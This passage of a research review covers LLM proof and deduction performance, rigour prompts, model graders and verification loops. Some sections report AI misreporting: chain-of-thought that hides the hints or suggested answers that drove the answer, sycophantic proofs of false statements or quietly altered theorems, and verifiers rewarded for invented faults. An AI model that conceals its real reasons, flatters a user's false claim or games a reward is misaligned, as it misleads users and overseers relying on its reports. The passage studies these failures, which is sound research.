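Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, looked more closely at where translation goes wrong. They gave seven models 520 short deduction questions. The models either reasoned in ordinary language or translated each question into first-order logic for a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof. When the prover could not parse the formulas, the researchers used a random guess as the answer.

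On unaltered questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 84% with the prover and 80% with written reasoning. When the researchers added irrelevant statements such as "All dresses are clothes", it scored 73% with the prover and 81% with written reasoning. Across the seven models, irrelevant statements lowered average accuracy with the prover by 4 to 11 points and barely affected written reasoning. Each added statement gives a model that tries to translate everything another chance to produce a formula the prover can't read, whereas a model that reasons in words can skip it. For the three weakest models, at most 37% of translations were readable when the text contained irrelevant statements.

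When the prover could read the model's formulas, the answers were usually more accurate than with informal reasoning, although those questions may also have been easier. Sending error messages back to the model reduced the number of unreadable formulas but did not consistently improve accuracy, which suggests many of the repaired formulas still had the wrong meaning.

Average accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points with both methods when Hoppe and colleagues negated a premise so that it contradicted common sense, for instance by stating that all men are immortal. The number of unreadable formulas did not rise, so the models must have been writing well-formed formulas that misrepresented the altered premise, an error that a prover cannot detect.

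The choice among equivalent notations also affected the translation. Negated premises lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 20 points when it wrote standard textbook symbols, but by 12 when it wrote the same logic in a format designed for theorem provers. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), another entry in the syllogism competition, reports that a four-billion-parameter model translated better into LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics, than into a parser's own syntax, and attributes this to the amount of LaTeX in the model's training data. The model judged syllogisms poorly by itself and was strongly influenced by their content, but it became useful when a prover did the deduction.

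*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a more selective method. Several models vote on whether an argument is valid, and the system calls Z3 only when the vote is close. Most answers therefore don't depend on a translation, which limits the damage from bad ones, but the method can't catch a mistake that the models agree on.

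## Proof tasks with an instruction to be rigorous

A solver can check whether a conclusion follows from a set of formulas, but mathematicians write most proofs in prose. An instruction to justify every step should matter more for these proofs than for numerical answers, because one bad step can invalidate a proof.

Models that do well on final answers can do badly on proofs. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, started with a 30-billion-parameter model that scored 69.2% on olympiad problems with short answers. The same model scored 33.8% on the easier half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 6.2% on the harder half. The short-answer and proof problems differ, so the need for rigour may not explain the whole gap.

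Final-answer tests can also hide large differences between models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) cites similar scores for three models on 500 MATH problems: 87.6% for GPT-4.1, 91.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 91.5% for DeepSeek 3.1. When the same models had to write logical proofs that a computer could check, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 94% and DeepSeek 3.1 49%.

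### Who grades a proof

Expert graders at the IMO score each problem out of seven points and give partial credit. Experts are slow and expensive, so most experiments use a language model as the grader. A proof checker such as Lean is more reliable than either, but someone has to write the statement and the proof in its formal language. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) predicts that people and models will keep grading most proofs in ordinary language until formal tools cover the breadth of research mathematics. It also reports that cheap models graded as accurately as the best ones when they had a reference solution.

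Model graders wrongly accept some proofs and wrongly reject others. In *LemmaBench* (2026), a test on research-level lemmas, experts reviewed 44 proofs that a model grader had passed and confirmed 67% to 83% of them. The grader also tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that a mathematician would ignore. With a grader like this, asking for rigour could raise a model's score by getting it to fill in details, even if its argument was already sound.

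The grader's prompt also affects how accurately it judges proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) compares several grading prompts. The grader's F1 score, which falls when it accepts a wrong proof or rejects a correct one, was 47 with one prompt and 71 with a version that included a rubric. This is a large gain from telling a model what standard to apply, although a rubric can also reveal what a correct solution should contain.

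### A rigour prompt on 200 proof problems

*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) reports one of the few direct tests of asking for rigour in proofs. Guo, Liu and colleagues collected 200 problems (52 junior-high, 88 senior-high and 60 undergraduate) and gave them to three reasoning models with four prompts.

The baseline prompt contained only the problem. The rigour prompt required every step to be "completely rigorous", ruled out appeals to intuition, diagrams or the word "obvious", and told the model to prove any non-trivial theorem it used. The self-check prompt told the model to write a draft, check the logic of each step, and repeat until it found no errors. The last prompt combined the rigour and self-check instructions. Each model wrote one proof per problem with each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the proof was completely correct.

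| Model | Problem alone | Rigour | Self-check | Both | "Best" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 24.5% | 28.0% | 24.0% | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 23.5% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 37.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% | 37.5% | 42.0% |

With the rigour prompt, Doubao produced seven more correct proofs, o4-mini one fewer and DeepSeek nine fewer. Across the three models, the total fell from 165 to 162 out of 600.

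None of these changes is good evidence of an effect, because a paired test on 200 problems can't reliably detect differences this small. DeepSeek's drop would be statistically significant only if the two prompts led to different verdicts on 21 problems or fewer. We can't tell from the totals how many verdicts differed, but with one attempt per problem the number could easily be higher, since rerunning an unchanged prompt in the chemistry experiment changed about 24% of the outcomes.

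All three models wrote more correct proofs with the combined prompt than with the problem alone, for a total gain of 15 proofs across 600 pairs, or 2.5 percentage points. The gain would be statistically significant only if the verdicts differed on fewer than 10% of the pairs, but it is a reason to run a larger test.

The "Best" column makes the prompts look more useful than they were, because it relies on choices that could only be made after seeing the results. For each model, Guo and colleagues took the highest score at each of the three school levels, whichever prompt produced it, and combined them. DeepSeek's 42.0% uses the combined prompt for junior-high and undergraduate problems but the problem alone for senior-high ones.

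As with the search for the best phrase, picking winners produces a gain even if all four prompts are equally good. Applying the same formula to each level $\ell$, with its $n_\ell$ problems, gives an expected gain over the average prompt of roughly

$$\frac{c_4}{200}\sum_{\ell}\sqrt{\frac{d\,n_\ell}{2}},$$

with $c_4 \approx 1.03$. If any two prompts give different results on 20% of the problems ($d = 0.20$), this is 4.0 points, and with $d = 0.30$ it is 4.9. The actual "Best" scores were 4.6 to 6.3 points above each model's average, so luck could explain most of the "untapped potential" that Guo and colleagues see in them.

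### The effect of a strict grader

Gemini's verdicts agreed well with human verdicts. On a sample of 240 proofs, the correlation between the two was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When they disagreed, Gemini was usually stricter. It sometimes rejected a proof as incomplete because the proof cited a correct but unfamiliar theorem.

The rigour prompt told models to prove such theorems, which gave them information about what this grader would accept. A model could gain marks by adding the proof of a theorem it had already used correctly. It could also lose marks, because each added proof could contain an error, and a single error fails the whole attempt. The two effects may partly cancel, and the overall scores can't separate them.

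The choice of grader affected the pass rate much more than the choice of prompt did. Gemini passed 37.0% of DeepSeek-R1-0528's baseline proofs, DeepSeek-R1-0528 itself passed 56.5%, and a newer Doubao model passed 65.5%. This 28.5-point range is more than six times the change from adding the rigour prompt. Guo and colleagues report the prompt experiment only with Gemini as the grader, and a more lenient grader might have ranked the prompts differently.

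Asking for a proof did not help in a test that graded only final answers. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, put "Please provide a strict proof step by step" before 90 AIME problems. The four models solved 12, 19, 30 and 59 problems, exactly as many as without the sentence. With ten attempts per problem, the totals with and without the sentence were also identical. Such exact ties are surprising given how much results usually vary between runs, and Yu and colleagues describe the experiment as only a proof of concept.

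Giving the models the core idea of each solution, in about a tenth of the solution's length, raised the weakest model's total from 12 to 42 and the strongest model's from 59 to 84. This is not a fair test of prompting, because the hint reveals part of the solution, but it suggests that the models were mostly missing a method, which an instruction to be rigorous does not supply.

### The "Rigor is Paramount" prompt and its checking loop

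In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) evaluated models' proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and concluded that the models were "inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning tasks". A few months later, Huang and Yang (2025) obtained much better proofs with the system described in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. The first instruction in its solver prompt is "Rigor is Paramount". The model is told that a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning counts as a failure, and that if it can't find a complete solution, it should present only the partial results it can prove.

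The solver prompt is the first part of a six-step loop:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews and improves that solution. This gives it a second reasoning budget, which it needs because Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its 32,768 reasoning tokens in the first step.
3. The same model, now with a prompt that makes it a strict grader, lists the faults in the solution. It labels each one a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the claim may be true but the support is incomplete. The prompt forbids it to repair anything.
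4. In an optional step, the model reviews the list and removes any fault that isn't real.
5. The model revises its solution using the list, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times. It rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure several times per problem. They report correct solutions to five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. They compared this with baselines from MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests. For each problem, MathArena had a model write 32 solutions and choose its best one for human graders. The baseline scores were 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok-4 and 38.1% for GPT-5.

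The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the rigour instruction, because the loop also added a second reasoning budget, a separate grading prompt, repeated revisions and a demanding rule for accepting a solution. Huang and Yang don't give the number of runs, so readers can't compare the computation with that used for the 32 baseline solutions. The scoring also differed, since the baseline percentages evidently include partial credit, while Huang and Yang counted solved problems and named no outside grader for their IMO proofs. In their first experiments, they also gave Gemini hints to use induction on one problem and coordinates on another. It later solved both without hints, but needed more computation.

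The paper includes no run with a plainer solver prompt, so it does not test whether the instruction to be rigorous improved the proofs. Huang and Yang informally reviewed a random selection of the first drafts, all written with the rigour prompt, and found their overall quality "pretty low". The instruction was therefore not enough to produce good proofs in one pass, though it may still have helped a little.

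There is better evidence that the loop as a whole works. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 university contest held after the code's release. The loop scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. This test used an outside evaluator and new problems, but it doesn't separate the effect of the wording from that of the extra computation and checking.

Li and colleagues later used the same loop with SU-01, which they had trained from their 30-billion-parameter starting model. Its score on IMO-ProofBench rose from 57.6% for a single response to 70.2% with the loop. On the 2026 USAMO, its score rose from 15 points to 35 out of 42, matching the best human score that year. Human experts graded the loop's contest solutions, while an automatic grader scored the single responses, so part of the 20-point rise could come from the difference in grading. The loop also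 used far more computation. On the USAMO problems, a typical first draft used 106,000 tokens, a revision 83,000 and a check 28,700.

### Training a model to assess its own proofs

Adding "check your proof carefully" to a single prompt may not provide the benefit of such a loop. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that when they asked their model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. The model could, however, repair flaws that the verifier pointed out.

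The researchers dealt with this through training. Mathematicians gave each proof in a sample a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. A verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score and inventing the faults, so they trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real. After they added this check to the reward, the meta-verifier's average rating of the fault reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same.

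The proof writer had to assess its own proof too. Let $s$ be the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the score the writer gave itself, and $m$ the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. For a response in the required format, the reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m.$$

If the proof is worthless ($s = 0$), the writer gets a reward of 0 for calling it perfect and 0.24 for admitting the failure and explaining it accurately. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. Training therefore rewarded the writer more for admitting a failed proof than for claiming it was correct, whereas a prompt can only ask for that honesty.

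The prompt contained a strongly worded request for rigor, with the full scoring rubric, an instruction to fix as many faults as possible, and the warning "You CAN'T cheat!" With this prompt and a large search, the model solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university contest where the best human score was 90. The search started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof, then ran for up to 16 rounds of revision. These scores reflect the training, the prompt and the search together.

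Li and colleagues tracked how their model's proofs and final answers changed at each stage of training. They first trained the model to imitate rigorous solutions, checks and repairs. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding first correct final answers and later complete proofs.

| Stage | Final answers | Proofs, easier half | Proofs, harder half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
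| After imitating rigorous solutions | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| After rewards for correct answers | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| After rewards for complete proofs | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |

Learning to write rigorous solutions made the model's proofs much better and its final answers worse. Li and colleagues think the training moved it away from quickly recovering an answer. The drop could also be ordinary damage from retraining, since they note that models often lose some ability when they learn a new style of long reasoning. Either way, it shows that a model's solutions can become more rigorous without its answers becoming more accurate. Rewarding correct answers then improved both, so the two are not opposed. The last stage of training added 13 points on the harder proofs and almost nothing on final answers, so testing only the final answers would have missed its benefit.

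### Proof writing in 2026

Models can now achieve scores in a single response that looked impressive in 2025. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 at high effort scored 80.7% on IMO-ProofBench without a loop. Models can also prove some research-level results. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports on the second round of First Proof, a test that mathematicians organised in 2026, in which the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems basically right.

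*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented olympiad result of 2026. With official IMO grading, an open system based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra earned 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. It received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The team largely followed DeepSeek's reward design but dropped the part that rewards honest self-assessment. They did not test the effect of this change separately, but the result shows that a system can reach this level without that reward if other checks are strong enough.

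Their system used three versions of the model: the standard release, one further trained on worked proofs, and one further trained by reinforcement learning. Each version wrote 16 proofs with each of eight prompts, for a total of 384 proofs per problem. The prompts called for different strategies, such as proving lemmas first, comparing possible routes or searching for counterexamples. They were meant to vary the attempts rather than to make each one more careful.

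Moshkov and colleagues compared other ways to use computation on 30 development problems worth 210 points, but they did not measure how much the variety of prompts helped. Doubling the attempts from the reinforcement-learning version, from 128 to 256 per problem, raised the score of its top-ranked proofs from 135 to 139. Adding 64 attempts from the version trained on worked proofs used about the same number of tokens and raised the score to 159. Revision also helped. When the standard model worked alone, its checks accepted proofs for 5 of the 30 problems in the first round and 23 by the eighth.

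The checks show that a written standard can do little to determine how proofs are graded. All three versions graded proofs with the same prompt, and a proof passed only if it received full marks on eight separate checks. The table compares their verdicts with those of a jury of three other models. The last row adds a panel of the two specially trained versions, which required 16 full marks.

| Grader | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
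|---|---|---|
| Standard release | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Trained on worked proofs | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Panel of the two trained versions | 1.1% | 81.3% |

With identical instructions, one version accepted seven times as many incorrect proofs as another. The team chose the very strict panel because accepting an incorrect proof ends the search, while a rejected proof can still be revised. A user with only one proof to check would not want a grader that rejects four out of five correct proofs.

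The system's own checks and the outside jury both overestimated the IMO score, at about 32 points, because both gave too much credit to the proofs for the two problems on which official graders awarded one point each. Repeating a check helps only if the errors vary from one check to the next. The contest run also used 2.31 billion tokens on six problems, far more than a longer prompt would require.

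### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker can catch errors that a model grader can miss. Arkoudas and Batzoglou based their tests on a small formal language whose rules fit in a short prompt. Their checker ignores minor notation errors and finds the first real error in a proof, so it can distinguish a poor strategy from a good one carried out badly. They found that the best models often had a sound strategy but made mistakes in individual steps.

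They also found that models often wrote an invalid step in a proof but rejected the same step when it appeared on its own. This supports checking a proof in a separate request, where the model's task is to assess the steps. It also suggests that some errors occur even when the model can apply the relevant rule, so reminding it to be logical may not prevent them.

Asking for a formal proof can make a model's mathematics worse. *FATE* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on advanced algebra problems with four prompts and graded the correctness of its ordinary-language reasoning. The model was right on 43% of problems when it had to write only mathematics, 39% when the prompt also showed the problem in Lean, and 33% when it had to produce a Lean proof as well. Telling it to write out the mathematics before the Lean code did not help; it scored 32%. The model had one attempt per problem, so the smaller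 gaps could be chance, but the pattern suggests that having to formalise a proof makes it harder to find one. For similar models, it may be better to ask for the proof first and request the Lean translation separately.

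## Confident reasoning that is wrong

A reader of a flawed proof has to find the invalid step among many sound ones, and the confident tone does not help. Such errors have several causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, asking a model to check its work more may catch an arithmetic slip, but it may also lead the model to replace a correct result with a wrong one.

### One false step carried forward

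Suppose a shop raises a price of 80 euros by 25%, cuts the new price by 25%, and then adds 10% tax. The price rises to 100 euros and falls to 75, so the total with tax is 82.50. A model that writes "the two changes cancel, so the price is still 80" will get 88 euros, because it calculates the tax correctly but on the wrong price.

Even rare errors matter in a long solution. If each of $n$ steps is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is $p^n$. With 50 steps and $p = 0.99$, that chance is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%.

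Real steps are not independent, and the result can change a great deal when errors cluster. A model might misread 1% of problems, get every step wrong on those, and make no other mistakes. Its steps would still be right 99% of the time on average, but 99% of its solutions would contain no errors.

Later checking also breaks the independence assumption, because whether an early error survives depends on what the model writes afterwards. Suppose checking repairs a share $r$ of the false steps but spoils a share $f$ of the correct ones. The reliability of a step after checking is

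$$p' = p(1-f) + (1-p)\,r.$$

If checking repairs 80% of false steps and spoils none, $p'$ is 0.998, and the chance that all 50 steps are correct is about 90%. If checking also spoils 1% of correct steps, that chance falls to 55%, which is worse than with no checking. Correct steps are so much more common than false ones that spoiling just 0.8% of them cancels the whole benefit. The formula still treats the checked steps as independent. A model that misread the problem may repeat the misreading when it checks, and then it will miss every error the misreading caused.

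A check late in a solution can make a correct answer much more likely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly solved a competition geometry problem. The researchers restarted the model many times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same answer. At step 305, the model wrote that the coordinates of one point might be wrong, and it found a sign error. This raised its chance of reaching the correct answer from about 52% to about 94%. At step 220, it had written a very similar sentence about a possible error in the setup, which did not change its chances.

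### Checks that undo correct work

Extra checking could make a model's answer worse. For example, a model might correctly calculate the mean of 4, 8 and 9 as 7, then miscount the numbers as four while checking, divide 21 by 4, and change its answer to 5.25.

In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 14 simple tasks, including adding, sorting and averaging lists of numbers. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, got 78.9% right with an average of 379 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to write long chains of thought, got 72.2% right with an average of 6,066 tokens. On one division problem, Phi-4-reasoning checked its answer three times and used 1,456 tokens, compared with 47 for Phi-4. On a problem about a mean, it got lost while checking its work and gave a wrong answer.

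The researchers also read about 5,000 responses from 24 models and sorted the long ones by pattern. In some, the model checked the same result repeatedly, contradicted itself in loops, or explored irrelevant ideas. In fewer than 2% of cases, it never stopped. In about 11%, the extra text broke the problem into useful parts.

They conclude that training on long reasoning causes much of this waste, but their own results are mixed. The smaller Phi-4-mini scored 54.6% and its reasoning version 70.2%, so the same kind of training went with a large gain. Prompts that asked Phi-4-reasoning to be concise cut its tokens by 63% but also lowered its accuracy, so at least some of the text that looked wasteful must have helped the model answer correctly.

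### Gaps in careful-looking proofs

An invalid step can lead to a right answer. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, but crossing out both threes in 13/34 also leaves 1/4, which is wrong. A grader who checked only final answers would miss the error in the first calculation.

Proofs have more places where such errors can go unnoticed. Guo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the faults in failed proofs into ten types. The same four types were the most common for all ten models they tested and at every level of difficulty.

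| Type of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical violation | A step breaks a rule of logic or algebra | From 1 < 2 and 0 < 5, subtracting to get 1 < −3 |
| Hidden assumption | The proof uses a theorem without establishing its conditions | Differentiating a function known only to be continuous |
| Vague argument | Intuition, a diagram or the word "obvious" replaces a reason | "The series converges because its terms get smaller" |
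| Incomplete proof | An essential part is missing | Proving only one direction of an "if and only if" |

The gap in a wrong argument can be small. In one published failure, the problem concerns two points on the curve $y = x^2 + bx - \tfrac14$, both to the left of its axis of symmetry, with whole-number x-coordinates $x_1 < x_2$. DeepSeek-R1 correctly derived that it needed to show $x_1 + x_2 < -b - 1$. It then argued that because the sum is a whole number less than $-b$, the sum must also be less than $-b - 1$. That does not follow, since 6 is less than 6.4 but not less than 5.4.

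The inequality is nevertheless true. The two numbers are different, so $x_1 \le x_2 - 1$, and $x_2 < -b/2$, which gives

$$x_1 + x_2 \le 2x_2 - 1 < -b - 1.$$

A few lines later, the model wrote that the numbers were different, but it repeated the inequality without deriving it. Every displayed formula in the proof is correct, and only the reason for one of them is missing.

Another failed proof concerns continuous functions $f$ and $g$ from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$, where $f$ is increasing. The task is to show that the integral of $f(g(x))$ is at most the integral of $f$ plus the integral of $g$. DeepSeek-R1 considered the cases $g(x) \le x$ and $g(x) > x$ separately. In the second case it wrote

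$$f(g(x)) \le 1 \le f(x) + g(x).$$

Nothing in the problem supports the second inequality. If $f(x)$ is 0.2 and $g(x)$ is 0.5, the sum is only 0.7. The false claim is easy to miss because it follows several true statements about the same quantities. Even the published commentary on this proof begins with a mistaken objection to the division into cases, which is sound because every $x$ belongs to exactly one case.

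Guo and colleagues checked Gemini's verdicts on whether a proof passed against human graders, but they report no such check on its labels for the type of error, so the labels are less certain. An instruction to be rigorous applies most directly to vague and incomplete arguments, yet their rigour prompt produced no clear gain. A model that treats a false inequality as true can justify every other step in a proof and still fail.

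The same pattern seems to occur in research-level mathematics. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) calls failed proofs from the First Proof test "fluently wrong", with the errors concentrated in a few unjustified claims on which the whole argument depends. Its categories of error include invented citations, premises introduced without proof, and unacknowledged changes to the problem. Scientific American reports that a basic language model given an unsolved problem will either respond that the problem is too hard or make up a solution or a citation.

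### Reasons written after the answer

A model may also settle on an answer for one reason and give a different reason in its written work. Suppose a prompt asks for 15% of 240 and adds that a professor thinks the answer is 32. A model might write that 10% is 24 and 5% is 8, for a total of 32. But 5% is 12, so the correct answer is 36. The wrong figure for 5% makes sense only as a way to reach the professor's number, but a reader who saw the reasoning without the prompt would take it for an ordinary arithmetic mistake.

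Turpin and colleagues (2023) established the usual test of whether a chain of thought discloses what influenced the answer. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these changed models' answers although the chains of thought never mentioned them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that a chain of thought can also give a false account of how the model reached its answer when the prompt contains no planted hint.

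*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights are public. The 498 questions came from MMLU and the graduate-level science set that Meincke and colleagues used. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The models acknowledged following a user's suggested answer 53.9% of the time.

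The reply a user sees may omit information that appears in the hidden reasoning. A keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final replies. The exact rates are uncertain, however. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and for suggested answers some of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

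Most of these questions test knowledge rather than formal reasoning. The closest result for logic is a study by Cornish and Rogers, described by Young, that tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful hints less than 2% of the time, so its successes alone would show almost no sign that it had used a hint.

Du and colleagues measured how suggesting an answer affects a model's reasoning. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas and, for each, suggested a verdict that most people had rejected. The suggestion raised the share of answers that agreed with that verdict from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at least one step that substantially changed the likely answer fell from 58% to 15%, so when given a suggestion, the model usually wrote out its reasons after the outcome was nearly certain. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026)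 describes similar evidence from *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which examined models' internal states and found that they sometimes settled on an answer early and kept writing.

On mathematics, only a minority of errors seem to come from the model favoring a wrong answer from the start. Du and colleagues sampled 1,800 solutions from each of three small Qwen models with long reasoning turned off. When the final answer was wrong, the model had been likely to give that answer from the beginning in only 1% to 3% of cases. With long reasoning turned on, this rose to 12.4% for the smallest model. Most wrong answers became likely only as the model worked through the problem, and with long reasoning this usually happened gradually.

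Among the smallest model's correct answers, by contrast, long reasoning raised the share that were likely to succeed from the first step onward, from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began to write. But they measured the chance of success when the model goes on reasoning, not when it must answer at once. A model that reliably works through 23 − 20 + 6 in writing would also score high from the start, even if it could not do the sum without the written steps.

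Written reasoning can be useful even when it omits hints. Lanham and colleagues showed that changing the steps can change the answer, and Du and colleagues cite work by Emmons and others suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. A model has less opportunity to invent reasons in a multi-step calculation than in a multiple-choice question with a suggested answer.

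### "Proofs" of false statements

Sometimes the error is in the question. If a user asks for a proof that $n^2 - 1$ is divisible by 16 for every odd number $n$, a model can write $n = 2k + 1$, obtain $4k(k+1)$, and claim that the product of two consecutive numbers is always divisible by 4. That product is always even, but it isn't always divisible by 4. When $n = 3$, $n^2 - 1$ is 8, so the statement the user wanted proved is false. The claim about consecutive numbers is the only wrong step in the "proof", and the requested conclusion doesn't follow without it.

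*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested how often this happens. A language model turned each of a set of problems from 2025 competitions into a plausible false statement. One original problem, for example, was to prove that a polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none. After a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad reviewed the results, 504 statements remained. A tested model failed if it missed the flaw and offered a proof. A panel of three calls to GPT-5-mini judged the responses and agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

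The first column of figures below covers all 504 statements. The other two cover only the 321 proof problems, split by whether the model could solve the original, true version.

| Model | "Proved" the false statement | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 33.3% | 56.4% |
| Grok-4 | 43.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% |
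| o4-mini | 46.6% | 37.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1% | 55.6% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 70.9% |

Most models were much more likely to offer a false proof when they couldn't solve the original problem, which is when a user most needs a warning. They also failed on some problems they could solve, even though they had the ability to notice the contradiction. When the researchers made it appear that the model itself had proposed the false theorem earlier in the conversation, the failure rate rose by up to 15.6 points.

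When Petrov and colleagues told the models to check whether the problem was correct before trying to solve it, DeepSeek-V3.1's failure rate fell by 34.1 points, to about 36%. This is a much larger effect than any rigour instruction had on proofs of true statements. The instruction to check the problem probably helped more because it changed the task. A request to prove a statement implies that the statement is true, and a model can try to justify every step without questioning that assumption.

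Most of the improvement came from responses that corrected the statement without saying so and proved the corrected version. The mathematics in these responses is sound, but they may mislead a user who does not notice that the theorem has changed. They are also good evidence that the prompt did more than make the model challenge statements indiscriminately, because the model had to work out the true statement.

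The MathArena project later tested models on harder material than *BrokenMath* (October 2025) used. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes this test, BrokenArXiv, which contains 87 false statements that the project made by altering results from recent research papers. A response succeeds if it identifies the statement as false or states that the model can't prove it. The table compares the models' May 2026 results on this test with their scores on proofs of true statements.

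| Model | 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad | False research statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were only three points apart on the olympiad, but 34 points apart on the false statements. A model can evidently be good at proving true theorems without reliably checking doubtful ones, though the later model's large gain suggests that developers can improve this quickly.

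A model can get a perfect score on a set of only false statements by rejecting everything, so a high score on such a set can be misleading. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, trained an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge research statements, using matched true and false versions. On an official set of false statements, the share it rejected rose from 40.4% to 86.9%. On a balanced set of 200 true and 200 false statements, however, it rejected about 79% of the false ones and 51.5% of the true ones.

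Those rates would make the model a poor filter. If 100 of 1,000 statements were false, it would reject 79 of them along with about 464 true ones, so only about 15% of its rejections would be right. Training did improve its verdicts, though. The ones it managed to give before training were right 47.6% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 63.9% afterwards. Petrov and colleagues guard against the same problem by reporting how many of the original problems each model solves. GPT-5 solved 58.2%, so its low failure rate did not come from refusing to prove things.

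### Stated confidence

Users could cope with false proofs more easily if models gave a reliable estimate of their own chance of being right. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c.$$

Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for instance, 80% should be right.

A model can be well calibrated without helping a user decide which answers to trust. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't use that confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. To be useful, confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

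Petrov and colleagues tested this second property. They sampled 16 responses to each false statement from two Qwen models, asked for a numerical confidence with each, and kept either the most or the least confident response. Neither rule helped much. The largest drop in failure rate was 6.4 points, for Qwen3-235B, and came from choosing the least confident response. A method based on the models' internal probabilities did not work either. The researchers did not compare the same model with more and less reasoning, so the test does not show whether reasoning makes confidence more or less accurate.

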